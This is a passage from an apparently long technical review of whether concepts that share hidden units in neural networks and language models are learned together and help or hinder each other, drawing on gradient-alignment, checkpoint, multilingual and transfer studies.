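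How a step on A affects B also depends on the dot product of the two inputs, x_A · x_B. If it is zero, meaning the inputs are at right angles, the step has no effect on B however many units they share. If it is negative, the signs in the table reverse. If the hidden units have trainable constants, x_A · x_B becomes x_A · x_B + 1, so even inputs at right angles affect each other.

The effect also disappears once the network has learned A, because e_A is then zero. Huang and colleagues proved a related result, that the limit on how strongly the common tasks can still change their encoder falls as the encoder captures more of those tasks' features. Two concepts can therefore share units long after training on one has stopped affecting the other.

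Transfer can't improve B if the network has already learned it. If B's error in the example is zero and everything else is unchanged, the step on A raises B's loss from 0 to 0.08 whether the products sum to +4 or −4, because either change moves the output away from its target.

Separate readouts are an important assumption here. In the example by Hinton and colleagues, chimpanzees and gorillas feed into the same output, "likes onions". Training on chimpanzees then also changes the outgoing weights that gorillas use, which adds −η e_A Σ hᵢ(x_A)hᵢ(x_B) to the output for gorillas, where hᵢ is the activation of unit i. ReLU activations are never negative, so every shared unit pushes the two outputs in the same direction through this term. In such a network, more overlap does spread more knowledge, which helps if what the network learns about chimpanzees is also true of gorillas.

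### Measuring the effect without tracing the units

The sum for a large language model is too long to write out by hand, but the total effect of a step is easy to measure. In the small network, the change in B's loss is approximately the change in B's output times B's error. This product equals −η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients, where an example's gradient lists how fast its loss changes with each weight.

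Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, derived the same relation for neural networks in general. After a small step of size ε on example 1, the loss on example 2 changes by

ΔL₂ = −ε g₁ · g₂

plus terms that shrink with ε². In the example, g₁ · g₂ is +4 when B's readouts are all positive. The formula predicts a drop of 0.40 in B's loss, while the actual drop is 0.32. When B's readouts are all negative, it predicts a rise of 0.40, and the actual rise is 0.48. The neglected terms make the outcome worse in both cases.

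Fort and colleagues call two examples stiff if a step on one lowers the loss on the other. They averaged either the sign of the dot product of the two examples' gradients or the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients. The two measures can differ considerably. In the helpful case in the table, the sign is +1 but the cosine is only 0.17, because two-thirds of each gradient's squared length belongs to readout weights that the other concept doesn't use.

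In one experiment, Fort and colleagues trained an image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. The dataset also sorts these classes into groups of five related ones, but the training labels did not include the groups. Training steps on one class still helped other classes in its group more than they helped the average class. A weaker pattern separated living from non-living things. A claim of transfer between related concepts needs this kind of evidence. Fort and colleagues did not examine whether the classes shared units, so we can't tell from this result whether overlap in units would have predicted the transfer.

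They also found that stiffness changes during training. In a small classifier for images of clothing, training steps on one class at first helped only that class, and later helped other classes too. When the networks began to overfit, that is, to fit details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class. When Fort and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, stiffness between the answer classes instead started out negative and rose towards zero.

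Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the idea to finetuning, the further training of a finished language model on selected examples. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the underlying formula. For a small step on one example, the change in a model's log-probabilities on another is approximately

−η × normalization × similarity × gap

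The gap is the difference between the model's prediction and the target on the training example, such as e_A in the small network. Similarity is the product of the two examples' output gradients, which in that network is (x_A · x_B) Σ aᵢbᵢ. Normalization accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to answer "4" for an image of a 9, but has almost no effect on its answer for a 0. The network treats 4s and 9s as similar, which is harmful here because they need different answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that something like this may explain certain hallucinations, in which a finetuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

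### Gradient alignment in recent language models

The formula is harder to apply to whole texts than to digits, because the input for each token includes the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, therefore considers only the first token of the answer. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) measured gradients directly, comparing those of training that aligns a model's representations across languages with those of two tasks. The cosine was generally higher for classifying sentences than for labeling parts of speech, where it was often close to zero or negative.

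*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) introduces a measure of how far changes in the loss on different tokens cancel out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token i. If a step lowers one token's loss by 0.4 and raises another's by 0.3, D is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or 0.86. The same calculation works for the gradients of one weight at a time.

Model size also affects the result, so two concepts that interfere in a small model may coexist in a larger one. Huang and colleagues added new tasks to the training text of OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. The tasks' gradients interfered less with each other in the larger models, which also learned rare and complex tasks that the smaller ones did not learn.

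Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) make the most direct comparison of unit overlap with transfer in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score reached 66.49 after the mathematics stage and fell to 59.90 after the question-answering stage. Yet when they trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. A full-model cosine can hide conflicts in a small part of the network, as when the readout weights diluted the cosine in the small example.

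Ding and colleagues then compared the 10% of MLP units in each layer that were most active in each domain. Mathematics and question answering had the highest overlap, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.515, where independent sets would have about 0.05. This was also the pair in which later training did the most damage. Overlap alone could not distinguish it from programming and mathematics, where training on one helped the other.

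The direction of the changes was more informative. For units that two domains had both changed strongly, Ding and colleagues measured the cosine between the two changes to each unit's weights. In the small network, after one step on each concept, this cosine has the same sign as the unit's contribution to g_A · g_B. Programming and mathematics mostly changed shared units in the same direction throughout the model. Mathematics and question answering changed them in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6, but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. The harmful pair therefore mixes help and conflict, and the sign in any one layer would not have been enough to predict the damage.

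They also intervened on parts of the network that were active in both domains, that training on question answering had changed strongly, and that the two domains had moved in conflicting directions. Undoing changes there, with a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy and had little effect on question answering. This is good evidence that the selected changes caused much of the loss, although whole domains are far broader than concepts such as "chair".

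A negative dot product may not be necessary for such damage. After the mathematics stage, the model is close to a minimum of the mathematics loss, so the gradient of that loss is nearly zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. The loss can still rise if later training moves the weights far enough in a sensitive direction, as it did in the small network when B's error was zero. Ding and colleagues found that the mathematics loss curved upwards four to seven times more sharply along the direction of the selected changes than along comparable random directions.

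Single steps also differ from long training in their symmetry. Since g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A, a small step on A helps B as much as an equally scaled step on B helps A, to a first approximation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry property for one-step influence in models that handle images and text. Over many steps, however, the gradients change. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer between types of knowledge could be much stronger in one direction than in the other, so the order in which a model learns two things can matter. The overlap score is symmetric, so it cannot capture such differences.

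## When units become shared during training

Joint acquisition is a claim about timing, so researchers can test it on training checkpoints. If it explains shared units, two concepts should share units from about the time the network learns them. The time between learning the two concepts should also be shorter for pairs that share many units than for equally common pairs that share few. Checkpoint studies mostly address the first prediction, and they suggest that it often fails.

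### Overlap in Pythia's checkpoints

Fedzechkina and colleagues followed expert units through the training of Pythia, a family of language models that were trained on the same text in the same order and have many published checkpoints. They used the models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion weights (70m, 1b and 12b) at steps 1, 512, 1,000, 4,000, 36,000, 72,000 and 143,000 (the end of training).

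The concepts came from MEN, a collection of 3,000 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The language model Mistral-7B generated sentences for each word, half tiny stories and half statements of fact. Each concept had 400 positive sentences and 1,000 negative ones about other concepts. Chance AP is therefore 400/1,400, or 0.29, so even the loosest cut-off for an expert unit, 0.5, is well above chance.

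At this cut-off, Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the overlap scores of 1,000 word pairs with the human ratings. At the end of training, the rank correlation was 0.70 for the 70m model, 0.77 for 1b and 0.79 for 12b. The correlation between human raters was 0.84. Overlap falls as word pairs become less similar, roughly in the order people would expect. This fills a gap left by the 2020 study, which published only the highest-scoring partners.

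Similarity between the models' vectors for single words matched human ratings much less closely, with a correlation of at most 0.25. That comparison is a bit unfair, because each set of expert units draws on hundreds of sentences, while a single word has no context. The 2026 version, *ExpertLens*, adds two stronger baselines, vectors for whole sentences and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Expert units matched human ratings better than either, and about as well as humans agree with each other.

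Fedzechkina and colleagues then tested whether shared units follow categories. They chose ten categories with four members each, such as "animal" with cat, dog, cheetah and horse. For each category, they took the units that were experts for all four members and calculated what percentage were also experts for the category word. The results for the 12b model, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Category | Step 1 | Step 512 | Step 4,000 | Step 143,000 |
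|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 0 | 63 | 42 |
| clothes | 0 | 0 | 47 | 43 |
| color | 1 | 2 | 57 | 54 |
| furniture | 0 | 0 | 69 | 70 |
| occupation | 0 | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| organ | 0 | 14 | 45 | 58 |
| sport | 0 | 0 | 75 | 76 |
| school subject | 0 | 33 | 68 | 66 |
| vegetable | 0 | 0 | 80 | 69 |
| vehicle | 0 | 0 | 80 | 74 |
| Mean | 0 | 5 | 60 | 58 |

One baseline paired each category word with random words, for example "animal" with jacket, liver, doctor and red. The other paired it with the members of a random category, for example "animal" with sock, shirt, jeans and jacket. At the end of training, both baselines were below 15% for every category, while the real categories ranged from 32% to 76%.

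The category structure appears between steps 512 and 4,000, within the first 3% of training. After that, individual categories move up or down, but the mean hardly changes. The 1b model shows much the same pattern. The 70m figures are too erratic to support much of a conclusion, probably because so few units are experts for all four members of a category. For instance, the 66.67% for organs at step 512 could come from just two units out of three.

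This timing gives little support to joint acquisition as an explanation for shared units. At the resolution of these checkpoints, the model learned about dogs, cats and potatoes in the same period, yet dogs and cats share far more expert units with each other than with vegetables. If everything is learned at about the same time, timing can't explain why some pairs share units and others don't. Finer differences could still exist between steps 512 and 4,000, but detecting them would take more closely spaced checkpoints.

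Surprisingly, words for members of a category tend to share more units with each other than with the category word. For example, "motorcycle" shares more units with "bicycle" than with "vehicle". Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that this may be because "motorcycle" and "bicycle" occur in more similar texts.

### The same structure in different units

Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared each concept's expert units at one checkpoint with those at the next. The overlap was low in all three models before step 36,000, and with stricter cut-offs the sets of expert units took even longer to stabilize. The researchers interpreted the early instability as a sign that the models had not yet acquired semantic knowledge.

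The category results make this reading doubtful, since the 12b model had as much category structure at step 4,000 as at the end. A made-up example shows how the structure can stay the same while the units change:

| Checkpoint | Expert units for "chair" | Expert units for "table" | Overlap of chair and table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 |
| Step 36,000 | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 |

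Chairs and tables have the same overlap at both checkpoints, but neither concept keeps any of its units from the earlier one. The model already represented both concepts before it used units 8 and 9 for either. Someone who examined only the later checkpoint would find that chairs and tables share these units, and might wrongly conclude that the model learned the two concepts together there. This is the main reason we can't tell from the shared units in a finished model when sharing began.

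The real turnover may be less extreme than in this example. If a concept's expert set grows from 100 units to 1,000 and keeps all the old ones, the overlap between the two sets is only 0.1, so the overlap score doesn't distinguish such growth from replacement. There is also no checkpoint between steps 4,000 and 36,000, and the sets could have settled at any point in that range. Even a perfectly stable set would not score 1, since different sentences for the same concept give an overlap of only about 0.8 in GPT-2.

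The later stability seems real, though. Units changed less during the last two gaps between checkpoints than during earlier ones, even though these gaps were the longest, at 36,000 and 71,000 steps.

### Features that turn

One possible cause of the turnover is that a feature's direction can change while its meaning stays the same. Suppose a furniture feature at first activates only unit A, and training gradually turns its direction until it activates only unit B. The network has represented furniture throughout, but a list of expert units would show A replaced by B.

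Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for such changes in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints (here 32). On a given token, each feature has the same strength for all checkpoints, but every checkpoint has its own vector for it. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training, and is close to zero if the feature doesn't exist yet.

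Some features were present at random initialization and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Once formed, they usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, and their directions kept turning slowly but stayed recognizably similar to the early ones. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which uses a series of SAEs trained on successive checkpoints, likewise describes drift in feature directions.

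Ge and colleagues also report a much sharper turn around step 1,000, with the directions before and after it nearly perpendicular. I am cautious about that result.

Before a feature forms, its vector is close to zero, so the vector's orientation is mostly noise. The slow rotation afterwards is better evidence of a real change in direction. This rotation could explain part of the turnover in expert units, although Ge and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream, where features can rotate more freely than inside an MLP.

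Since so many features begin to form around the same step, a shared early start is weak evidence that two concepts are related. Later features form at more widely spread times. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features that depend on the wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also found thresholds in training at which SAE features for semantic categories emerge.

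In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) give examples of words that came to share a feature only after the model could handle some of them. They measured how much each feature in Pythia-1B contributed to choosing the right verb form, as in "the students are". They compared checkpoints after 1 billion tokens (roughly step 500), 4 billion tokens (roughly step 2,000) and 286 billion tokens.

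A feature for the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its total effect at the first of these checkpoints, 33% at the second and 15% at the last. For a feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", the shares were 2%, 68% and 30%. The model seems to have relied more on word endings early in training and to have used a common feature for "students" and "bloggers" later. Because these are hand-labeled examples, they illustrate one way sharing might develop but don't show how common it is.

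All of these dates depend on what researchers measure. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, showed that a model's hidden vectors can contain information before its readout, the table of weights that turns those vectors into word scores, can use it. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scores "is" higher than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". But when the finished model's readout is applied to the same hidden vector, "are" scores higher.

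He et al. found that Pythia's readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600, when broad WordNet categories such as nouns for animals become detectable in its weights. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between hidden information and outputs sooner, with little effect on the final loss. In a test of joint acquisition based on outputs, two concepts could therefore improve together merely because the readout improved for both.

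### One concept in several languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied a case where sharing developed much more slowly. They asked whether a multilingual model uses the same units for a concept in different languages. They mainly studied BLOOM-560M, an open model with 560 million weights. They checked the key results on the larger BLOOM-7B1 and on a small model they trained on 16 languages, saving checkpoints more often.

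They took 200 WordNet senses from OneSec, the dataset used in the 2020 study, and used a model to translate the English sentences into the other languages. For each concept and language, they ranked the MLP units by AP and kept the top 500. They measured overlap as the share of these 500 units that two languages have in common.

This share was low early in training. By step 400,000, two languages shared on average about 83 of their top 500 units for a concept, or one-sixth. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 MLP units, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. The correlation between languages across all units' AP values rose similarly. It tended to be higher between languages with the same script, but four Dravidian languages also correlated closely with each other despite having different scripts.

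Some of this overlap may come from the sentences, because each concept has the same sentences in every language. If the English sentences about earthquakes often mention Japan, so do the Spanish ones, and a unit that responds to Japan could rank high for earthquakes in both languages. But the sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so they can't explain the increase unless units for topics like Japan also became shared across languages.

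An untrained copy of the model served as a control, since ranking its units also produces a top 500 for every concept. The first layer held more of these units than any other layer, probably because an untrained model can only pick out a concept by the words its sentences have in common. At step 1,000, the first layer held an even larger share, which suggests that the model was still relying on individual words. By step 100,000, many of the top units were in the middle layers, and the overlap between languages was concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The first layer had many top units but little overlap between languages, so shared pieces of words can't account for most of the sharing.

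Riemenschneider and Frank also forced units to be active, as Suau and colleagues had done. They used only Spanish sentences to find the top 500 units for a concept, set those units to their typical values for that concept, and let the model write from only a start-of-text marker. At step 1,000, it produced mostly punctuation. At step 10,000, the units for "earthquake" led to Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes. At step 400,000, the corresponding units led to English text about earthquakes in Japan. Across all 200 concepts, the most common output language also changed from Spanish to English.

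The change suggests that the early units represented the concept together with its language, while the late ones represented mainly the concept. English is the most common language in BLOOM's training text, so the model probably defaults to it when nothing indicates another language. Units found with Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text, which is also consistent with the model favoring common languages.

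In this case, sharing came after learning. By step 10,000, the model had learned enough to write about earthquakes in Spanish, before the large overlap with other languages appeared. The gap that He and colleagues found between hidden information and outputs would strengthen this conclusion, since the model may have learned about earthquakes before it could write about them.

Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the change as compression, in which a model with limited capacity first stores a concept separately for each language, then merges the copies. Their measurements fit later merging better than joint acquisition, but don't show how the merging happens. Units that first responded only to Spanish might start responding to English too. Or new units might respond to both languages from the start and replace the old ones, which would be closer to joint acquisition. The turnover in Pythia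 makes replacement plausible. Tracking each of the top Spanish units from step 10,000 to the end of training could distinguish the two possibilities.

The result also concerns one concept in several languages, rather than two concepts in one language, like chairs and tables. A model may well store "house" and the Spanish "casa" separately at first because they appear among different words. The words "chair" and "table" appear in similar sentences from the start of training, so their units could become shared much earlier, as happened with the categories in Pythia.

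### Why related items can be learned at the same rate

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows how similar contexts can lead a network to learn concepts together. It analyzes a linear network with one hidden layer that learns the properties of items. The network's output for an item x is W₂W₁x, and training starts from very small random weights.

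Their method splits the table of items and properties into modes by singular value decomposition. Each mode links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties, and has a strength s, which is larger if the mode accounts for more of the table. Saxe and colleagues proved that the network learns each mode separately, along an S-shaped curve. If a mode's strength in the network starts at a small value ε, learning it takes a time of about

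t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Strong modes are therefore learned first.

Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as examples. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: it flies, swims, has bark or has petals. If ε is 0.001, the formula gives:

| Mode | Strength s | Learning time (in units of τ) |
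|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 6.9 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 6.9 |

The canary and the salmon have the same position on the mode for animals versus plants, so the network learns at the same time that both of them move. The statistics of the data cause this joint acquisition of related items. But the network also learns to tell a canary from a salmon at the same time as it learns to tell an oak from a rose, although these two distinctions have only their strength in common. Learning two things at the same time therefore does not prove that they are related, as was also the case in the networks that Huang and colleagues studied.

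In the theory, the canary and the salmon have practically identical hidden patterns between times 4.3 and 6.9, with a cosine of 1, so every hidden unit responds to both in the same way. The cosine falls to 0.37 when the network learns to tell them apart. Sharing comes before separation here, the opposite of what happened with languages in BLOOM.

While the patterns are identical, the network makes the same prediction about flying for both items, although only one of them can fly. Its prediction that a salmon flies rises from 0 to 0.25 with the first mode and to 0.5 with the second, then drops back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

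In a similar calculation, sharing can increase late in training. A network learns the English words "house" and "bird" and the Spanish words "casa" and "pájaro". Each word has two properties that it shares with the other word in its language, one that it shares with its translation, and one of its own. The network first learns what all four words have in common. It then learns the difference between the languages, which lowers the cosine between "house" and "casa" from 1 to 0.08. Finally, it learns the difference in meaning, which raises the cosine to 0.32. The cosine rises because the network learns the weaker pattern that the two words share after the stronger one that separates them, not because separate copies have merged.

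This is another possible explanation for the rising overlap in BLOOM, but it doesn't explain the Spanish text about earthquakes at step 10,000 very well. In the example, the network learns the meaning of "casa" and "house" through one common mode, so it would never know the meaning in Spanish alone. The linear theory seems to lack something needed to explain the model's early Spanish units, perhaps because a real network can reorganize what it has already learned.

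The theory also doesn't determine which units two items will share. It fixes the hidden patterns only up to a rotation, and a rotation can change what individual units respond to, as in the earlier example of plural and past tense. Two networks could therefore have different top sets even if they learned the same things at the same times.

The proof also assumes that the network has a hidden layer and that the inputs are uncorrelated, which is far from true of words in sentences. In a network with a single table of weights, the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which gives 7.9, 7.5 and 6.9 for the three strengths in the example, so all three are learned at almost the same time. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the model learned "animal" before "dog", so it is unclear whether it learned categories in order from broad to narrow.

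### Timing and shared cells in the brain

Experiments on mice provide stronger evidence for a link between timing and sharing, because the researchers set the interval between experiences themselves and could attribute differences in overlap to it. Cai and colleagues (2016), in *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, let mice explore different enclosures and varied the time between visits. Enclosures visited five hours apart activated more of the same cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, than enclosures visited a week apart. After a shock in one enclosure, the mice also showed more fear in an enclosure they had visited within hours of that one. A theoretical study by Gastaldi and colleagues (2021), *When shared concept cells support associations*, found that such links need a minimum number of shared cells, but that with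 too many, the network can no longer recall the two concepts separately. A comparable experiment on a language model would train two copies on the same sentences about two concepts, with the concepts presented close together in training for one copy and far apart for the other, and then compare how much the units for the two concepts overlap in each copy.

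## Whether concepts that share units help or hinder each other

Whether training on one concept helps or harms another depends partly on the weights leading out of the shared units, so researchers have to test it directly rather than infer it from when the concepts are learned or how much their units overlap. Most such experiments use whole tasks, such as translation, but Yao and colleagues ran one on individual concepts.

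### Related concepts trained together

A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about dogs, so it is hard to tell what it learned from any particular text. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing concepts. They took facts about 500 concrete concepts, such as "dog", and 500 abstract ones, such as "love", from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. They then used GPT-5 to make up a new name for each concept, so "a dog is able to run" became a fact about something unfamiliar. Where ConceptNet listed several things that dogs can do, they kept only one, so that each question had a single correct answer. Each of the 3,075 facts appeared in 30 wordings during training, and the tests used new wordings.

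For each target concept, they ranked the other concepts by how similar their facts were. They then trained a model on the target together with the 100 most related concepts, 100 from the middle of the ranking, or the 100 least related. The table shows the average probability that the trained models gave to the correct answers about the target:

| Model | Most related | Middle | Least related |
|---|---|---|---|
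| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

All four models learned the target concept worst when they learned it alongside related concepts. The figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B come from groups of 20, because with groups of 100 it did almost equally well in all three conditions (0.851, 0.858 and 0.867). In this model and in Qwen3-4B, the gap between conditions appeared early in training, peaked around the middle and then narrowed. Learning related concepts together therefore seems to slow larger models down more than it limits what they eventually learn.

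Models in the experiment learned the target less well alongside related concepts than alongside unrelated ones. No model learned the target alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of concept hinders learning the target.

Related concepts often have the same answers, which could have confounded the comparison. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large with 75 companions per target, chosen so that their answers shared no content words with the target's. They also kept the mix of question types the same in every condition. The average probability was still 11.6 percentage points lower with related companions than with unrelated ones, and 79% of the targets showed the effect. Allowing related companions to share answers with the target raised the target's probability by 2.2 points, so identical answers help slightly and the harm comes from some other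 aspect of being related.

Yao and colleagues suspect that related concepts compete for the same pathways. To look for these pathways, they extracted a circuit for each concept, which is a part of the network that can perform most of the task by itself. They estimated how much each connection between components, such as attention heads and MLPs, contributes to favoring the correct answer over a wrong one. They kept the highest-scoring connections until the circuit preserved 70% of the full model's performance. The Jaccard similarity between circuits clustered around moderate values for highly related concepts and was lower and more scattered for less related ones.

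This fits the suspicion, but it is weak evidence about shared units. A circuit is a set of connections, and the method treats each MLP as one component. An MLP in GPT-2 Large has 5,120 hidden units, so two concepts could rely on the same connection without sharing any hidden units. The researchers also observed the overlap without changing it, so the concepts' relatedness could increase both the overlap and the interference even if neither caused the other.

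Competition between similar answers could explain the result just as well, as in Ren's example of handwritten 4s and 9s. If one made-up animal is covered in fur and another in wool, learning the first fact probably makes the model more likely to answer "fur" for both. The repeat experiment excluded identical words but not similar ones. This explanation also accounts for the small benefit of identical answers, since answering "fur" for both animals is correct if both are covered in fur.

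### Kinds of knowledge learned in sequence

Training on one kind of knowledge and then another gave a more encouraging result. Yao and colleagues divided the facts into five kinds: categories (a dog is an animal), synonyms and antonyms, parts and wholes, properties and uses, and locations. They trained one copy of a model on a source kind and then on a target kind. Another copy spent the first stage on biographies of fictional people, for the same number of steps, before training on the same target. They defined transferability as

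T(S → T) = (score after S and T − score after biographies and T) / |score after biographies and T|

where the score is the average logit of the correct answers, that is, the raw number that the model later converts into a probability. Learning about categories first raised the later score for synonyms and antonyms by 63.74%.

The 63.74% is a relative increase in the score, for example from 10 to 16.4. It doesn't mean that the model answered 63.74% more questions correctly. In this example, adding 10 points to every word's score in both copies would leave their predictions unchanged but shrink the improvement to 32%, so the size of the effect is harder to interpret than its sign.

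The benefits also depended on the order. Learning properties and uses first helped considerably with both categories and synonyms, but learning either of those first helped much less with properties and uses. Learning most other kinds of knowledge first helped little with parts and wholes. Some of the benefit may come from getting used to the made-up names and short sentences, which the biographies don't provide. But such familiarity should help in both directions, unless one kind of knowledge covers many more of the names than the other.

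Yao and colleagues then compared transfer with convergence, which measures how similar the target knowledge's circuits are in the two copies of the model. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of knowledge types, they extracted the target's circuit from both copies and calculated the Jaccard similarity. If the copy that began with biographies uses connections 1, 2, 3 and 4 for synonyms, and the copy that began with categories uses 3, 4, 5 and 6, the circuits share two of six connections, so convergence is 2/6, or 0.33. In GPT-2 Large, the rank correlation between convergence and transferability was −0.76, so when a source helped more, the target's circuits in the two copies tended to overlap less.

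Convergence compares two circuits for the same target knowledge, in models with different training histories. It doesn't compare the source's circuit with the target's, so the correlation doesn't show whether overlap between those two helps or prevents transfer. The correlation does suggest that when a source helps a model learn the target, it also changes how the model processes that knowledge. Some of this correlation is expected, because a source with no influence would produce both zero transfer and nearly identical circuits. The 20 pairs also aren't independent, since each target appears in four of them with the same comparison model.

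The two experiments' results may differ more because of the facts the model learned than because of how much of the network those facts shared. Joint training required different answers to similar questions about different concepts, whereas the two stages of sequential training could concern the same concept. Knowing that something is an animal, for example, narrows down its possible synonyms.

Training on unrelated material can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy on what it learned earlier. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts and then on the fictional biographies, its accuracy on four-option questions about the facts fell from 92.2% to 40.0%. In the experiments with made-up concepts, those with denser circuits tended to lose more (a correlation of 0.46), as did those that the model had learned most strongly. The second relationship is partly a result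 of the method, because the researchers calculated both the initial gain and the later loss from the same score at the end of the first stage.

The circuits were still useful for choosing which training examples to mix into the second stage. With examples for the 1% of concepts with the densest circuits, the model retained the correct next word for 22.5% of the facts, compared with 11.8% when the 1% was chosen at random. Density is measured within each concept's own circuit, so it doesn't reflect overlap with other concepts.

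### Earlier evidence from prompts and pruning

Researchers had already linked shared units to transfer between tasks. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied soft prompts, which are short series of vectors placed in front of a model's input. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights. They trained a prompt for one task and then used it, unchanged, for another. Prompts worked well between tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis, but were often no better than random vectors when the tasks were of different types.

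To predict which prompts would transfer, Su and colleagues ran the model on each prompt alone and recorded which MLP units in the top three layers had an activation above zero. They measured the overlap between two prompts as the cosine similarity of these on-off lists. If each prompt activates 100 units and 40 are shared, the overlap is 0.4. The rank correlation between overlap and transfer was 0.50 in RoBERTa-Large and 0.37 in T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. Comparing the prompt vectors directly predicted transfer almost as well, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.34.

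The correlation between overlap and transfer also fell as T5 models grew. Su and colleagues suggest that large models have many interchangeable units, so two prompts can have the same effect through different ones. They trained three prompts for each task from different random starting points and counted only the units that all three activated, which raised the correlation in T5-XXL from 0.37 to 0.46. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) restricted the comparison to units that encode a skill needed for the task, and the average correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Overlap seems to predict transfer better when it excludes units that contribute little, which is another reason to distrust a score based on the top 1% of units regardless of quality.

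However, the prompt experiments never changed the model's weights, so learning one task could not alter the units used for another. The correlations show that prompts which activate similar units are often interchangeable, but not that training a shared unit for one task improves it for another.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) changed the weights of small language models that could pick out the names of people, places and organizations in a text. They ranked all units by how differently each responded to place names than to other words, removed the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models. Removing these units lowered DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. After only two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915.

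The units that took over place names had usually responded to similar words already. One unit in DistilBERT at first responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight passes, its top words were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". It had picked up more words related to places while keeping "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues suggest that its earlier role had prepared it for the new one.

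That is plausible, but they warn against drawing a definite link, and their data support that caution. In DistilGPT2, most units responded to similar words before and after, whether or not they had come to represent place names. The ranking of units by importance also looks doubtful in that model. Removing the supposedly most important units lowered its F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The experiment does show how a unit can come to serve two concepts at different times. But it didn't compare how fast a model relearns place names with and without the units for similar concepts, so it doesn't show that the old concept helped the model learn the new one.

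### Experiments that change the sharing

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who altered which parts two tasks could share. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on sentiment analysis, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each. They used a method closely related to that of Yao and colleagues to find the 400 most important connections for each dataset. Their results for LLaMA-3.2-1B include several pairs with almost the same overlap:

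| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering) | CoQA (question answering) | 30.75% | +198% |
| KDE4 (translation) | Tatoeba (translation) | 30.25% | +5% |
| SQuAD (question answering) | KDE4 (translation) | 30.50% | −7% |
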